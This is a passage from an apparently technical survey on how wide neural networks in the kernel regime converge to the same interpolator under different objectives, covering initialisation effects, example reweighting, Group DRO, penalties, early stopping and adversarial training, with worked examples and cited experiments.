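Let $g_i=\nabla_w f(x_i;w_0)$ be the gradient of the network's output on training example $x_i$, taken at the initial weights $w_0$. Each step of gradient descent on the linearised network adds a linear combination of these gradients to the weights. The gradients $g_i$ never change, so the objective affects only the coefficients. After any number of steps, the weights have the form $w_0+\sum_i a_i g_i$. If a network has one output, ten million weights and 50,000 training examples, its weights can move in at most 50,000 independent directions.

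*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that for linear models this holds for any step size and for random batches, since a batch gradient combines some of the same vectors. It also holds for momentum when the weights start at zero, as the weight change $w-w_0$ in the linearised network always does. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can leave the span because they rescale the step for each weight.

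Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart (2020), in *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?*, prove that when networks of large width $m$ are trained with squared loss, a small learning rate and the same initial weights, full-batch gradient descent and SGD end at functions that differ by at most order $1/\sqrt m$, whatever the batch size.

Only one point in the span can give a particular set of fitted outputs. Suppose two points in the span gave the same fitted outputs. Their difference $d$ would be a combination of the $g_i$ and would satisfy $d\cdot g_i=0$ for every $i$. A combination of vectors that is perpendicular to all of them is zero, so the two points are the same.

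The span is guaranteed to contain a solution for every possible set of fitted outputs only if no training gradient is a linear combination of the others. Equivalently, the matrix $K(X,X)$ of kernel values for every pair of training inputs must be invertible. According to Nonnenmacher and colleagues, this holds for very wide networks with random biases if all the training inputs are different. Without biases, no two inputs can be parallel. For example, a ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so it cannot fit arbitrary targets at both $x$ and $2x$.

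The solution in the span is also the one closest to the initial weights, because any other weights with the same fitted outputs differ from it by a vector perpendicular to the span, which can only add distance. Zhang and colleagues restate this in terms of functions, and neither description involves the loss. If the norm of a function is the length of the shortest weight change that produces it, training finds the interpolator $f$ for which $f-f_0$ has the smallest norm, where $f_0$ is the initial function. When $f_0$ is zero, this is the minimum-norm interpolator.

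### The formula for the trained function

Let $z$ be the vector of fitted outputs at the end of training. A weight change $\sum_i a_i g_i$ changes the fitted outputs by $K(X,X)\,a$, so reaching $z$ requires $a = K(X,X)^{-1}(z-f_0(X))$. The output at any input $x$ is then

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,(z - f_0(X)),$$

where $K(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and each training input. The initial weights and the training inputs determine everything on the right except $z$, so the objective can affect the function only through $z$. Plenk and colleagues derive this formula for general losses, with or without a penalty on the distance from the initial weights.

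For example, take two training inputs, zero initial outputs and

$$K(X,X)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K(x,X)=(0.8,\;0.6).$$

The row $c(x)=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}$ works out as $(0.667,\;0.267)$, so the output at $x$ is $0.667z_1+0.267z_2$.

| Fitted outputs $z$ | Output at $x$ |
|---|---|
| $(1,-1)$ | 0.40 |
| $(0.8,-0.8)$ | 0.32 |
| $(2,-1)$ | 1.07 |

The new input $x$ is more similar to the first training input than to the second, so the first fitted output has more effect on the output at $x$. Raising the first fitted output from 1 to 2 raises the output at $x$ by 0.667.

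If two objectives start from the same weights but reach different fitted outputs $z_A$ and $z_B$, subtracting one formula from the other cancels the initial function:

$$f_A(x)-f_B(x) = c(x)\cdot(z_A-z_B).$$

The gap at $x$ is at most the length of $c(x)$ times the length of $z_A-z_B$. The coefficients in $c(x)$ depend on the network and the inputs but not on the labels or the objective. At a training input, $c(x)$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the gap there is the difference between the two fitted outputs at that input.

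Away from the training data, the fitted functions can differ by more than they do at any training input, especially when some training inputs are nearly identical under the kernel. Suppose the off-diagonal entries of $K(X,X)$ are 0.9 and $K(x,X)$ is $(0.8, 0.5)$. The coefficients on the training outputs are then about 1.84 and −1.16, so if the fitted outputs differ by 0.1 and −0.1, the outputs at $x$ differ by about 0.3.

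### When two objectives give the same fitted outputs

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers every smooth loss that has its minimum, and a zero gradient, only where the fitted outputs $z$ equal the targets $y$. The average of $|f(x_i)-y_i|^p$ qualifies for any $p>1$. Multiplying each example's loss by a fixed positive weight does not move the minimum. Training to convergence on any of these losses therefore gives $z=y$, and so the same function. Ordinary cross-entropy does not qualify, because no finite scores minimise it.

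Zhang and colleagues tested this with a ReLU network that had two hidden layers of 500 neurons. They trained it on four points from the curve $\sin(4x)$, once with squared loss and once with a fourth-power loss, starting from the same weights both times. The two trained functions overlapped at all 500 test inputs. The problem is very small, but the experiment is useful because the approximation theorem does not cover an unpenalised fourth-power loss, whose gradient shrinks too fast near the targets to meet the theorem's conditions.

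The result depends on the network having enough weights to fit every target. Suppose a model can output only a single constant, and the targets are 0, 0 and 3. Squared loss gives the constant 1, while fourth-power loss gives about 1.33 because it penalises the largest error more heavily. Nonnenmacher and colleagues show that a linearised network with far fewer weights than examples typically has only one minimiser of squared loss, so the initial weights and the optimiser do not affect the final function. The objective still affects it, whereas an over-parameterised network trained to convergence learns a function that depends on the initial weights and stays the same under many changes of objective.

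### Early stopping, penalties and different targets

Early stopping breaks the fourth premise because it ends training while the fitted outputs still depend on the path. For a squared loss of $\tfrac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, the fitted outputs at time $t$ are

$$z_t = y - e^{-K(X,X)t}\,(y-f_0(X)),$$

as *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* shows. In the example with targets $(1,-1)$, the errors on the two training inputs shrink together as $e^{-0.5t}$. Under the fourth-power loss $\tfrac14\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^4$, they shrink as $1/\sqrt{1+t}$, which is much slower near the end. Both losses eventually give 0.40 at $x$, but at time 100 the fourth-power loss has reached only 0.36.

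A penalty keeps the fitted outputs away from the targets even after training has converged. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, add $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|w-w_0\|^2$ to the squared loss and show that the trained linearised network is

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,(K(X,X)+\beta I)^{-1}(y-f_0(X)),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The weights stay within the span, because the penalty pulls them straight back towards $w_0$, so the earlier formula still holds with a different $z$. For a general convex loss, Plenk and colleagues show that $z$ solves

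$$K(X,X)\,\nabla\mathcal C(z)+\beta z=\beta f_0(X).$$

The loss now affects the endpoint through its gradient, so two losses with the same minimum can give different functions:

| Output at $x$, targets $(1,-1)$ | Squared loss | Fourth-power loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stopped at time 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Penalty with $\beta=0.125$ | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Stopping early and adding a penalty give the same rounded values here because the targets lie along a single eigenvector of the kernel matrix. The targets $(2,-1)$ combine two eigenvectors, and with them squared loss gives 0.94 when training stops at time 3.2 and 0.91 with the penalty. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found a similarly close but inexact match on CIFAR-10. Stopping early had much the same effect on kernel predictions as adding a constant to the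 diagonal of the kernel matrix, and longer training corresponded to a smaller constant.

Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the distance of the weights from zero, breaks the second premise as well as the fourth. The initial weights usually lie partly outside the span of the training gradients, and weight decay shrinks that part too. Lee and colleagues note that weight decay leads to different solutions from a penalty on the distance from initialisation, and that in practice it can stop even wide networks from matching kernel methods.

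Objectives can also have different targets. Suppose one objective trains a binary classifier's score towards $+1$ or $-1$ with squared loss, and another applies cross-entropy to softened labels, which give the correct class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. The second loss is smallest at scores of $\pm\log 9$, or about $\pm2.2$. If both networks start from the zero function, the formula implies that the second network's output is about 2.2 times the first's at every input. The outputs always have the same sign, so the two classifiers predict the same class everywhere. If the fitted outputs are not proportional, as with $(1,-1)$ and $(2,-1)$, the networks' signs can differ at some inputs.

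### What the initial weights leave behind

The formula separates into two parts:

$$f(x)=\underbrace{c(x)\cdot z}_{\text{interpolator}}+\underbrace{f_0(x)-c(x)\cdot f_0(X)}_{\text{left over from initialisation}}.$$

The first part is the minimum-norm interpolator of the fitted outputs. The second is the initial output at $x$ minus the value the kernel would predict there from the initial outputs on the training data. This second part is zero at every training input, so it does not affect the training loss.

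In the running example with targets $(1,-1)$, suppose one seed starts with outputs $(0.3,-0.3)$ on the training inputs and $0.5$ at $x$. The leftover part is $0.5-0.12=0.38$, so the trained network gives $0.40+0.38=0.78$ at $x$. A second seed starts with $(-0.3,0.6)$ on the training inputs and $-0.2$ at $x$. Its leftover part is $-0.16$, so its trained network gives $0.24$. Both networks fit the data exactly under the same objective, but their outputs at $x$ differ by $0.54$. The outputs from the two objectives that gave $0.40$ and $0.32$ differed by only $0.08$.

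The leftover part can also cause a change of targets to flip the predicted class when it otherwise would not. If the leftover part is −0.35 at $x$ and the change of targets moves the interpolator's value from 0.40 to 0.32, their sum moves from 0.05 to −0.03.

Zhang and colleagues checked the decomposition on a dataset of Boston house prices. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden neurons on 400 examples, starting from unusually large weights. They then estimated the two parts by training separate networks, and the sum of the parts closely predicted the original network's outputs on the 106 test examples.

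Nonnenmacher and colleagues trace the leftover part back to the weights. For a ReLU network with $L$ layers of weights and no biases, they write the trained function under squared loss as

$$f(x)=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y+\frac1L\,\nabla_wf(x;w_0)\cdot(w_0-Pw_0)+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

where $Pw_0$ is the component of the initial weights that lies in the span of the training gradients. Training can never change the other component, $w_0-Pw_0$, so its effect remains. The factor $1/L$ arises because multiplying every weight by $s$ multiplies the network's output by $s^L$, which implies that $f(x;w)=\tfrac1L\,w\cdot\nabla_wf(x;w)$.

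The same property determines how the leftover part depends on the size of the initial weights. Let $\sigma$ be a factor that multiplies the weighted sum in each layer. The initial function and the leftover part are then both proportional to $\sigma^L$, so halving $\sigma$ in a three-layer network cuts the leftover part to an eighth. The interpolator does not change, because $\sigma$ cancels between $K(x,X)$ and $K(X,X)^{-1}$. With random biases, the bound falls only in proportion to $\sigma$, because the output layer's bias is scaled only once.

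To test this, Nonnenmacher and colleagues trained wide two- and three-layer networks on 100 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. All the networks reached the same very low training error. At small $\sigma$, the networks were close to the interpolator. At large $\sigma$, the squared test error grew roughly as $\sigma^{2L}$, as the theory predicts.

Making $\sigma$ very small slows training and increases the width required for the linear approximation. Without biases, the kernel is proportional to $\sigma^{2L}$, so halving $\sigma$ in a three-layer network makes training 64 times slower at the same learning rate. Nonnenmacher and colleagues recommend reducing $\sigma$ in stages and stopping when the validation error no longer improves or training becomes impractically slow.

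### Two seeds under one objective

Greater width does not remove this dependence on the seed, because the initial function stays random. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* shows that, in the infinite-width limit with squared loss, the trained output at $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution across seeds. Its mean is the minimum-norm interpolator's value at $x$, and its variance is the variance of the leftover part, $f_0(x)-c(x)\cdot f_0(X)$.

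Suppose that in the running example the initial outputs have the same covariances as the kernel, with a variance of 1 at $x$. After training, the variance at $x$ is about 0.31, and the root mean squared gap between the outputs of two seeds is about 0.78. If two different losses both train to the same targets, they produce identical functions from the same initial weights. Across seeds, the functions have the same average and the same spread under both losses.

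More training data reduces the leftover part, but possibly very slowly. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, study wide ReLU networks with $d$ input variables and ordinary random initialisation. They conclude that the mean squared error falls no faster than about $N^{-3/(d+3)}$ as the number of examples $N$ grows, even when the target function is smooth and training stops at the ideal time. With ten input variables, halving the error would take about twenty times as much data. They suggest that kernel theory may therefore not fully explain why real networks perform so well.

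### Removing the effect of initialisation

Averaging the outputs of several seeds reduces the leftover part, because its mean across seeds is zero. Averaging over 64 seeds cuts its typical size to an eighth. Making the initial output zero removes it from a single network. *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) describes a simple way to do this, called centring, which stores a copy of the initial weights and subtracts the initial function from the output throughout training and testing. The "shifted network" of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues lets the user choose the function from which training starts.

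Zhang and colleagues instead train two copies of the network, with weights $w$ and $w'$ that start out equal, and use the output

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}f(x;w)-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}f(x;w').$$

The copies' outputs cancel at the start, so the initial output is zero. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the kernel stays the same. Methods that need less computation can change the kernel. For example, duplicating only the last hidden layer's neurons and giving the duplicates opposite output weights also produces a zero output, but Zhang and colleagues show that the earlier layers' contributions to the kernel then vanish, because the gradients passing back through the duplicates cancel. The network would start from zero but converge to a different interpolator.

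Infinitely wide networks with zero initial output do not need to share a seed to learn the same function. At finite width, the kernel still varies between seeds, so the learned functions differ somewhat. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a single fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons reached 47.8% test accuracy. Centring, which sets the initial output to zero, raised this to 53.2%. An ensemble of 64 uncentred networks reached about 58%, the same as kernel regression with the NTK. Centring therefore closed only about half the gap, which is consistent with another source of variation between seeds, such as the kernel. The equal accuracy of the ensemble and the kernel predictor fits the theory, but does not prove that they compute the same function.

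For convolutional networks that average their features over all positions in the image, however, centring raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 81.3%. An ensemble of these networks reached 84%, well above the kernel's 77%. Averaging over seeds therefore did not produce the kernel's function, so random initial outputs cannot be the main source of the discrepancy for these networks.

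## Reweighted, worst-case and adversarial objectives

When a linearised network fits every target, giving each example's loss its own fixed positive weight does not change the function the network learns. Yet engineers weight examples to get a different function, one that does better on rare groups or in new conditions. Some objectives also change the example weights during training, or perturb the inputs.

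### Example weights and worst-case losses

Training data often contain too few of the inputs that matter in deployment. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each input by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training. The weighted average loss over the training distribution then equals the unweighted average loss in deployment. When the examples fall into $K$ known groups, the usual choice is to give every group the same total weight, so each example in a group of $n_k$ examples gets the weight $1/(Kn_k)$. With five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, each 0 gets a weight of 0.1 and the 1 gets 0.5.

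Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is for cases where nobody knows the distribution in use. It minimises the largest average loss that any distribution close to the training distribution can produce:

$$\min_f\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the training distribution, $D$ measures how far $Q$ is from it, and $\rho$ sets the limit. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm for Group DRO, which considers only mixtures of known groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, so Group DRO minimises the loss on that group. The algorithm keeps a weight $g_k$ for each group and updates it at every step:

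$$g_k^{(t)} \propto g_k^{(t-1)}\exp\!\big(\nu\,\hat R_k(f^{(t-1)})\big),$$

where $\hat R_k$ is the average loss on group $k$ and $\nu$ is a step size. Each example in the group gets the weight $g_k/n_k$. If $\nu$ is 0.1 and one group's loss exceeds another's by 1, the ratio of their weights grows by about 10% in a single step.

Zhai and colleagues group all these methods as generalised reweighting (GRW). At step $t$, a GRW method takes a gradient step on $\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$, where the example weights $q_i^{(t)}$ sum to 1. Importance weighting keeps the weights constant, while Group DRO changes them during training. ERM is the case where every weight equals $1/N$.

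### Why the example weights drop out

An example weight rescales one training gradient but doesn't add a new direction, so the five-premise argument survives even when the weights change at every step. For linear models with squared loss and linearly independent inputs, Zhai and colleagues prove that every GRW method whose training error reaches zero ends at the same interpolator as ERM from the same start. For wide networks they prove that, with a small enough learning rate,

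$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\big|f^{(t)}_{\mathrm{GRW}}(x)-f^{(t)}_{\mathrm{ERM}}(x)\big| = O(m^{-1/4})$$

at any test input $x$ of length at most 1, where $m$ is the width. The gap therefore vanishes as the network widens.

The theorem for wide networks assumes that each example weight converges to a positive value. The running example shows why. Its kernel values are 0.5 between the two training inputs and $(0.8, 0.6)$ between them and $x$. With targets $(1,-1)$ and any positive weights, the network's output at $x$ converges to 0.40. If the second weight is exactly zero, the network fits only the first target and the output converges to 0.80. A weight of 0.001 still leads to 0.40, but the error on the second example then shrinks only as about $e^{-0.00075t}$, so for a long time the output is close to what it would be without that example.

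Group DRO plausibly meets the assumption. The logarithm of the ratio between two groups' weights is $\nu$ times the accumulated difference in their losses, and that difference is finite if the losses fall exponentially. A version of DRO that gives zero weight to the examples the network currently fits best may not meet the assumption, but the theorem for linear models still covers it if its training error reaches zero.

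Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, using a linear model with 784 weights. ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO all reached zero training loss and converged to the same weight vector, with a length of about 0.63. The group weights in Group DRO converged to positive values. Because the model is exactly linear, this experiment tests the algebra but doesn't show how wide a real network has to be for the result to hold.

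### Penalties and early stopping bring the weights back

Suppose the objective also includes the penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w-w_0\|^2$. For squared loss and a zero initial function, the linearised network then ends at

$$f(x)=K(x,X)\,\big(K(X,X)+\mu\,Q^{-1}\big)^{-1}y,$$

where $Q$ is the diagonal matrix of final example weights. A small weight $q_i$ acts like a large penalty on fitting example $i$. The running example gives these outputs when each example's loss is $\tfrac12 q_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$:

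| Output at $x$, targets $(1,-1)$ | Weights $(0.5,0.5)$ | Weights $(0.9,0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, stopped at time 2 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| No penalty, stopped at time 20 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| No penalty, trained to convergence | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Penalty $\mu=0.005$ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Penalty $\mu=0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.44 |

With $\mu=0.5$ and weights $(0.9,0.1)$, the fitted outputs at the two training points are 0.60 and 0.13, so the second has the wrong sign. Swapping the two weights changes the output at $x$ from 0.44 to −0.25, which flips the predicted class.

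The weak penalty makes little difference because the network still nearly fits both targets. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the penalised network's average training loss ends below $\varepsilon$, its output at any test input of length at most 1 differs from that of unpenalised ERM by at most order $m^{-1/4}+\sqrt\varepsilon$. In a linearised network, the gap at $x$ is $c(x)\cdot(z-y)$, where $z$ is the vector of fitted outputs. The $\sqrt\varepsilon$ appears because an average squared loss of $\varepsilon$, with the factor of ½, means that $z-y$ has length $\sqrt{2N\varepsilon}$. This bound can be loose for large training sets. With 50,000 examples and an average loss of 0.001, the length of $z-y$ is 10.

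In the six-image experiment, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 left the training losses near zero, and the three methods still converged to the same weights. With a coefficient of 10, the losses stayed well above zero and the three models differed.

The guarantee is weaker for classification with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. Zhai and colleagues show that a wide, lightly regularised network predicts the same class as a fixed max-margin classifier however the training examples are weighted, but only where that classifier's score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is proportional to $(-\log 2\varepsilon)^{-1/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the training loss. Cutting the loss from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ lowers the threshold by only about a third, so the weights could still affect many uncertain predictions.

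### Weighting in real networks

Before this theory existed, experiments had found that the effect of the weights fades during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the fraction of test images that the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that fraction no longer had a clear relation to the weights. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect, since the networks could still fit the noisy labels.

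The networks also largely agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their seed. On images from the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, the figures were 74% and 71%. However, each weighted model's prediction was a majority vote over nine seeds, which removes much of the random variation, while the seed figures compare single runs. This slightly inflates the weighted models' agreement relative to that of the seed runs, so the figures do not establish that the weights matter less than the seed.

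Byrd and Lipton used cross-entropy and ordinary networks, so the squared-loss theorems don't cover their experiments, but the results mostly follow the same pattern. A penalty on the squared network weights restored some of the effect of the example weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions, and reweighting the remaining examples did not undo the change, just as a weight of exactly zero differs from a small positive one in the two-point example. Residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, fit the pattern less well. They still responded to the example weights after 1,000 passes, and the effect vanished without batch normalisation. Byrd and Lipton could not identify the mechanism.

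The effect of importance weighting can take longer to fade than training usually lasts. BERT, a language model that engineers typically fine-tune for three or four passes over the training data, needed more than 100 before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on CIFAR-10, also found that weighting had an effect early in training and that a penalty restored some of it.

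Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, where a difference between objectives should be easiest to see. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the rarest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and negation words are a misleading clue.

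| Worst-group test accuracy, ERM / Group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | – |
| Stopped early | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

The results on CelebA and MultiNLI match the theory, with almost no difference between the networks at convergence and large differences when something prevents a perfect fit. The Waterbirds results do not. Both networks classified every training image correctly, and their average test accuracies were 97.3% and 97.4%, yet they must disagree on at least 16.9% of test images in the group where ERM does worst. Several of the theorem's conditions fail here, since perfect training accuracy does not imply zero training loss and the networks used batch normalisation and a standard weight penalty. The experiment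 does not show which of these factors caused the disagreement.

The strong penalty on Waterbirds was 10,000 times the usual one, but the model trained with Group DRO still classified 99.1% of the training images correctly. Zhai and colleagues say a penalty must significantly lower training performance to make a difference. That is true of the loss, which their theorem concerns, but the drop in training accuracy can evidently be small.

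They also doubt that early stopping is a general remedy, because in evaluations on real applications these methods rarely beat ERM clearly, even with early stopping. The table does show gains, but on datasets with known groups and a strong misleading clue.

### When weighting still works

Recent work has focused on two cases the theorems don't cover, unfinished training and models that cannot fit all their data. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) analyse a simplified model in which training adjusts each example's last-layer features directly. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, unweighted training takes about $\sqrt R$ times as long to tell two rare classes apart as two common ones. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, the model learns both distinctions at the same time.

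A similar pattern appeared in a small convolutional network trained on four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the unweighted loss, the network separated the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weighting, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. In the simplified model, training with either objective leads to the same fitted outputs, but the model has no test inputs, so it doesn't show whether the two final functions agree away from the training data.

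Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study last-layer retraining, in which engineers freeze a trained network and refit only its final linear layer. That layer often has fewer weights than there are examples and cannot fit them all, so the example weights matter. For squared loss and Gaussian inputs, they derive the weight on the rare class that equalises the two classes' error rates:

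$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\Big(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta},$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the rare and common classes and $\delta$ is the number of layer weights per example. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the conventional weight is 4. With one layer weight for every five examples, the formula gives 7. As $\delta$ approaches 0.4 the required weight goes to infinity, and beyond that no weight equalises the errors. In this setting, weighting loses its power to balance the classes well before the model can fit every example. On CelebA photographs, the best weight also rose as the number of retraining examples fell.

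*Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025), a direct response to Zhai and colleagues, proves that weighted ERM can have a tighter error bound than plain ERM in selected regions of the input space. The bound concerns statistical error, whereas Zhai and colleagues compare the endpoints of two training runs, so a tighter bound for one method does not show that two over-parameterised networks trained to convergence differ.

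### Training on perturbed inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Adversarial training defends against this by minimising the loss on the worst small perturbation of each training input:

$$\min_w\sum_i\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\rho}\ell(f(x_i';w),y_i).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum by taking several gradient steps that raise the loss and projecting the input back onto the ball of radius $\rho$ whenever it leaves.

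Adversarial training seems to break the five-premise argument. The network's weights move along gradients taken at perturbed inputs, and these gradients generally lie outside the span of the gradients at the original training inputs. A function can also fit every training target and still have a high adversarial loss, because it may change sharply near the training inputs. Nevertheless, Fu and Wang (2023) conclude in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* that long adversarial training leads a wide network back to the function that ordinary training would have produced.

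Their derivation replaces the ball with a search that follows the loss uphill from $x_i$ for a fixed time $S$ at a learning rate $\eta_i$. In the linearised version, the search uses the initial network's input gradient at the clean input, $\nabla_xf_0(x_i)$, throughout. For squared loss and a single output, the search then multiplies the network's error on that example:

$$f(x_i')-y_i=e^{\eta_iS k_i}\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad k_i=\|\nabla_xf_0(x_i)\|^2.$$

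Fu and Wang's linearised network also takes the gradients with respect to the network weights at the clean inputs. Under gradient flow, its output changes as

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=-\sum_iK_0(x,x_i)\,e^{\eta_iSk_i}\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

This is the equation for squared loss with example weights $e^{\eta_iSk_i}$, so adversarial training in the linearised model is a form of reweighting. The attack speeds up training on some examples, but the network still ends at the same interpolator.

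### What the approximations remove

The result depends heavily on replacing the ball. If the search doubles each error, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.2 but an error of zero stays zero, so the search stops moving an input once the network fits its target exactly. A real attacker can choose any point in the ball, and the worst-case loss there is positive unless the function equals the target throughout the ball. The original objective therefore keeps flattening the function around the training inputs after the network has fitted them. To keep the modified search equally strong, the learning rate would have to grow without limit as the errors shrank, but Fu and Wang's argument assumes that the perturbations are small.

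Their approximation theorem also lets the number of input variables go to infinity along with the layer widths, although a CIFAR-10 image always has 3,072 values. It covers only a fixed training period, while the predicted fading happens as training time goes to infinity. The assumption of a fixed kernel is also doubtful, because Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found that in practical networks the NTK changes much faster under adversarial training than under ordinary training, and gives more weight to features that withstand perturbations.

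Fu and Wang tried to explain robust overfitting, in which adversarial training, after a certain point, keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images while accuracy on attacked test images falls. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) had measured this effect across several datasets. In the table, an $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every pixel value by up to the radius, and an $\ell_2$ attack can change the image as a whole by a Euclidean length of up to the radius.

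| Accuracy on attacked test images | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, radius 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, radius 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$, radius 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

If the effect of adversarial training disappeared completely, these networks would be about as vulnerable as ordinary ones, which PGD fools almost every time. On CIFAR-10 they lost only about a seventh of their best accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack. The ImageNet network lost most of its robustness under $\ell_2$ attack, which is closer to the prediction. Longer training might have reduced robustness further, but the CIFAR-10 networks were still far more robust than ordinary ones.

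Fu and Wang report a similar gap. Their three-layer fully connected networks, trained adversarially on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, reached 26.9% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 8/255, while the corresponding infinite-width predictor for ordinary training reached 2.8%. Their theory describes a mechanism that could contribute to robust overfitting, but it does not show that real networks trained with and without attacks converge to similar functions.

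Noisy targets make the predicted endpoint even less desirable. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies ordinary training with squared loss and no adversarial examples. Hou, Peng and Yang prove that a wide network stopped at the right time achieves the best possible rate of adversarial error for smooth target functions. If training continues to the minimum-norm interpolator, the adversarial error is at least of order $\log(Nr^d)$, where $N$ is the number of training points, $r$ the attack radius and $d$ the number of input variables. Roughly $Nr^d$ training points lie within the attacker's reach, and the interpolator reproduces the noise in all their targets. The attacker can move the input to the point with the worst noise, and the largest noise value grows with $Nr^d$.

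### Making the difference last

Stopping early is the simplest way to preserve an objective's effect. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found that stopping at the best point matched the gains of nearly all the newer methods they examined, and that no penalty or data augmentation did better on its own.

Fu and Wang build a similar idea into a kernel predictor. Their method, Adv-NTK, learns a separate effective training time for each example by minimizing error on attacked validation images. For the three-layer architecture, this raised accuracy under attack from 2.8% to 23.5%.

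Other methods let training finish but change the values it fits. Under squared loss, one can give a rare class larger targets. In the running example, changing the targets from $(1,-1)$ to $(1,-2)$ lowers the output at $x$ from 0.40 to 0.13, with no penalty. Logit adjustment has a related effect under cross-entropy. It adds a class-specific constant to the network's scores inside the loss, or multiplies them by a class-specific factor. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the scores up, so an added constant eventually becomes negligible, but a factor does not. According to Zhai and colleagues, only the multiplicative version changes where training ends.

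The same reasoning explains why ordinary example weights fade under cross-entropy and how a different loss can preserve them. Let $s$ be the score in favour of the correct class. For large $s$, logistic loss is close to $e^{-s}$, and multiplying it by a weight $q$ gives

$$q\,e^{-s}=e^{-(s-\log q)}.$$

The weight only shifts the score by a constant. A polynomial-tailed loss falls like $s^{-\alpha}$ instead, and

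$$q\,s^{-\alpha}=\big(s/q^{1/\alpha}\big)^{-\alpha},$$

so the weight rescales the score by a factor that never becomes negligible. For example, take a linear model with two training inputs that are perpendicular and equally long. If $\alpha=1$, giving one example eight times the weight of the other makes its final score twice as large.

For high-dimensional linear classifiers, *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2023) relates both remedies, multiplicative adjustment and example weights on slowly falling losses, to cost-sensitive interpolation, in which the size of the target depends on the class.

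## Squared loss and cross-entropy in wide networks

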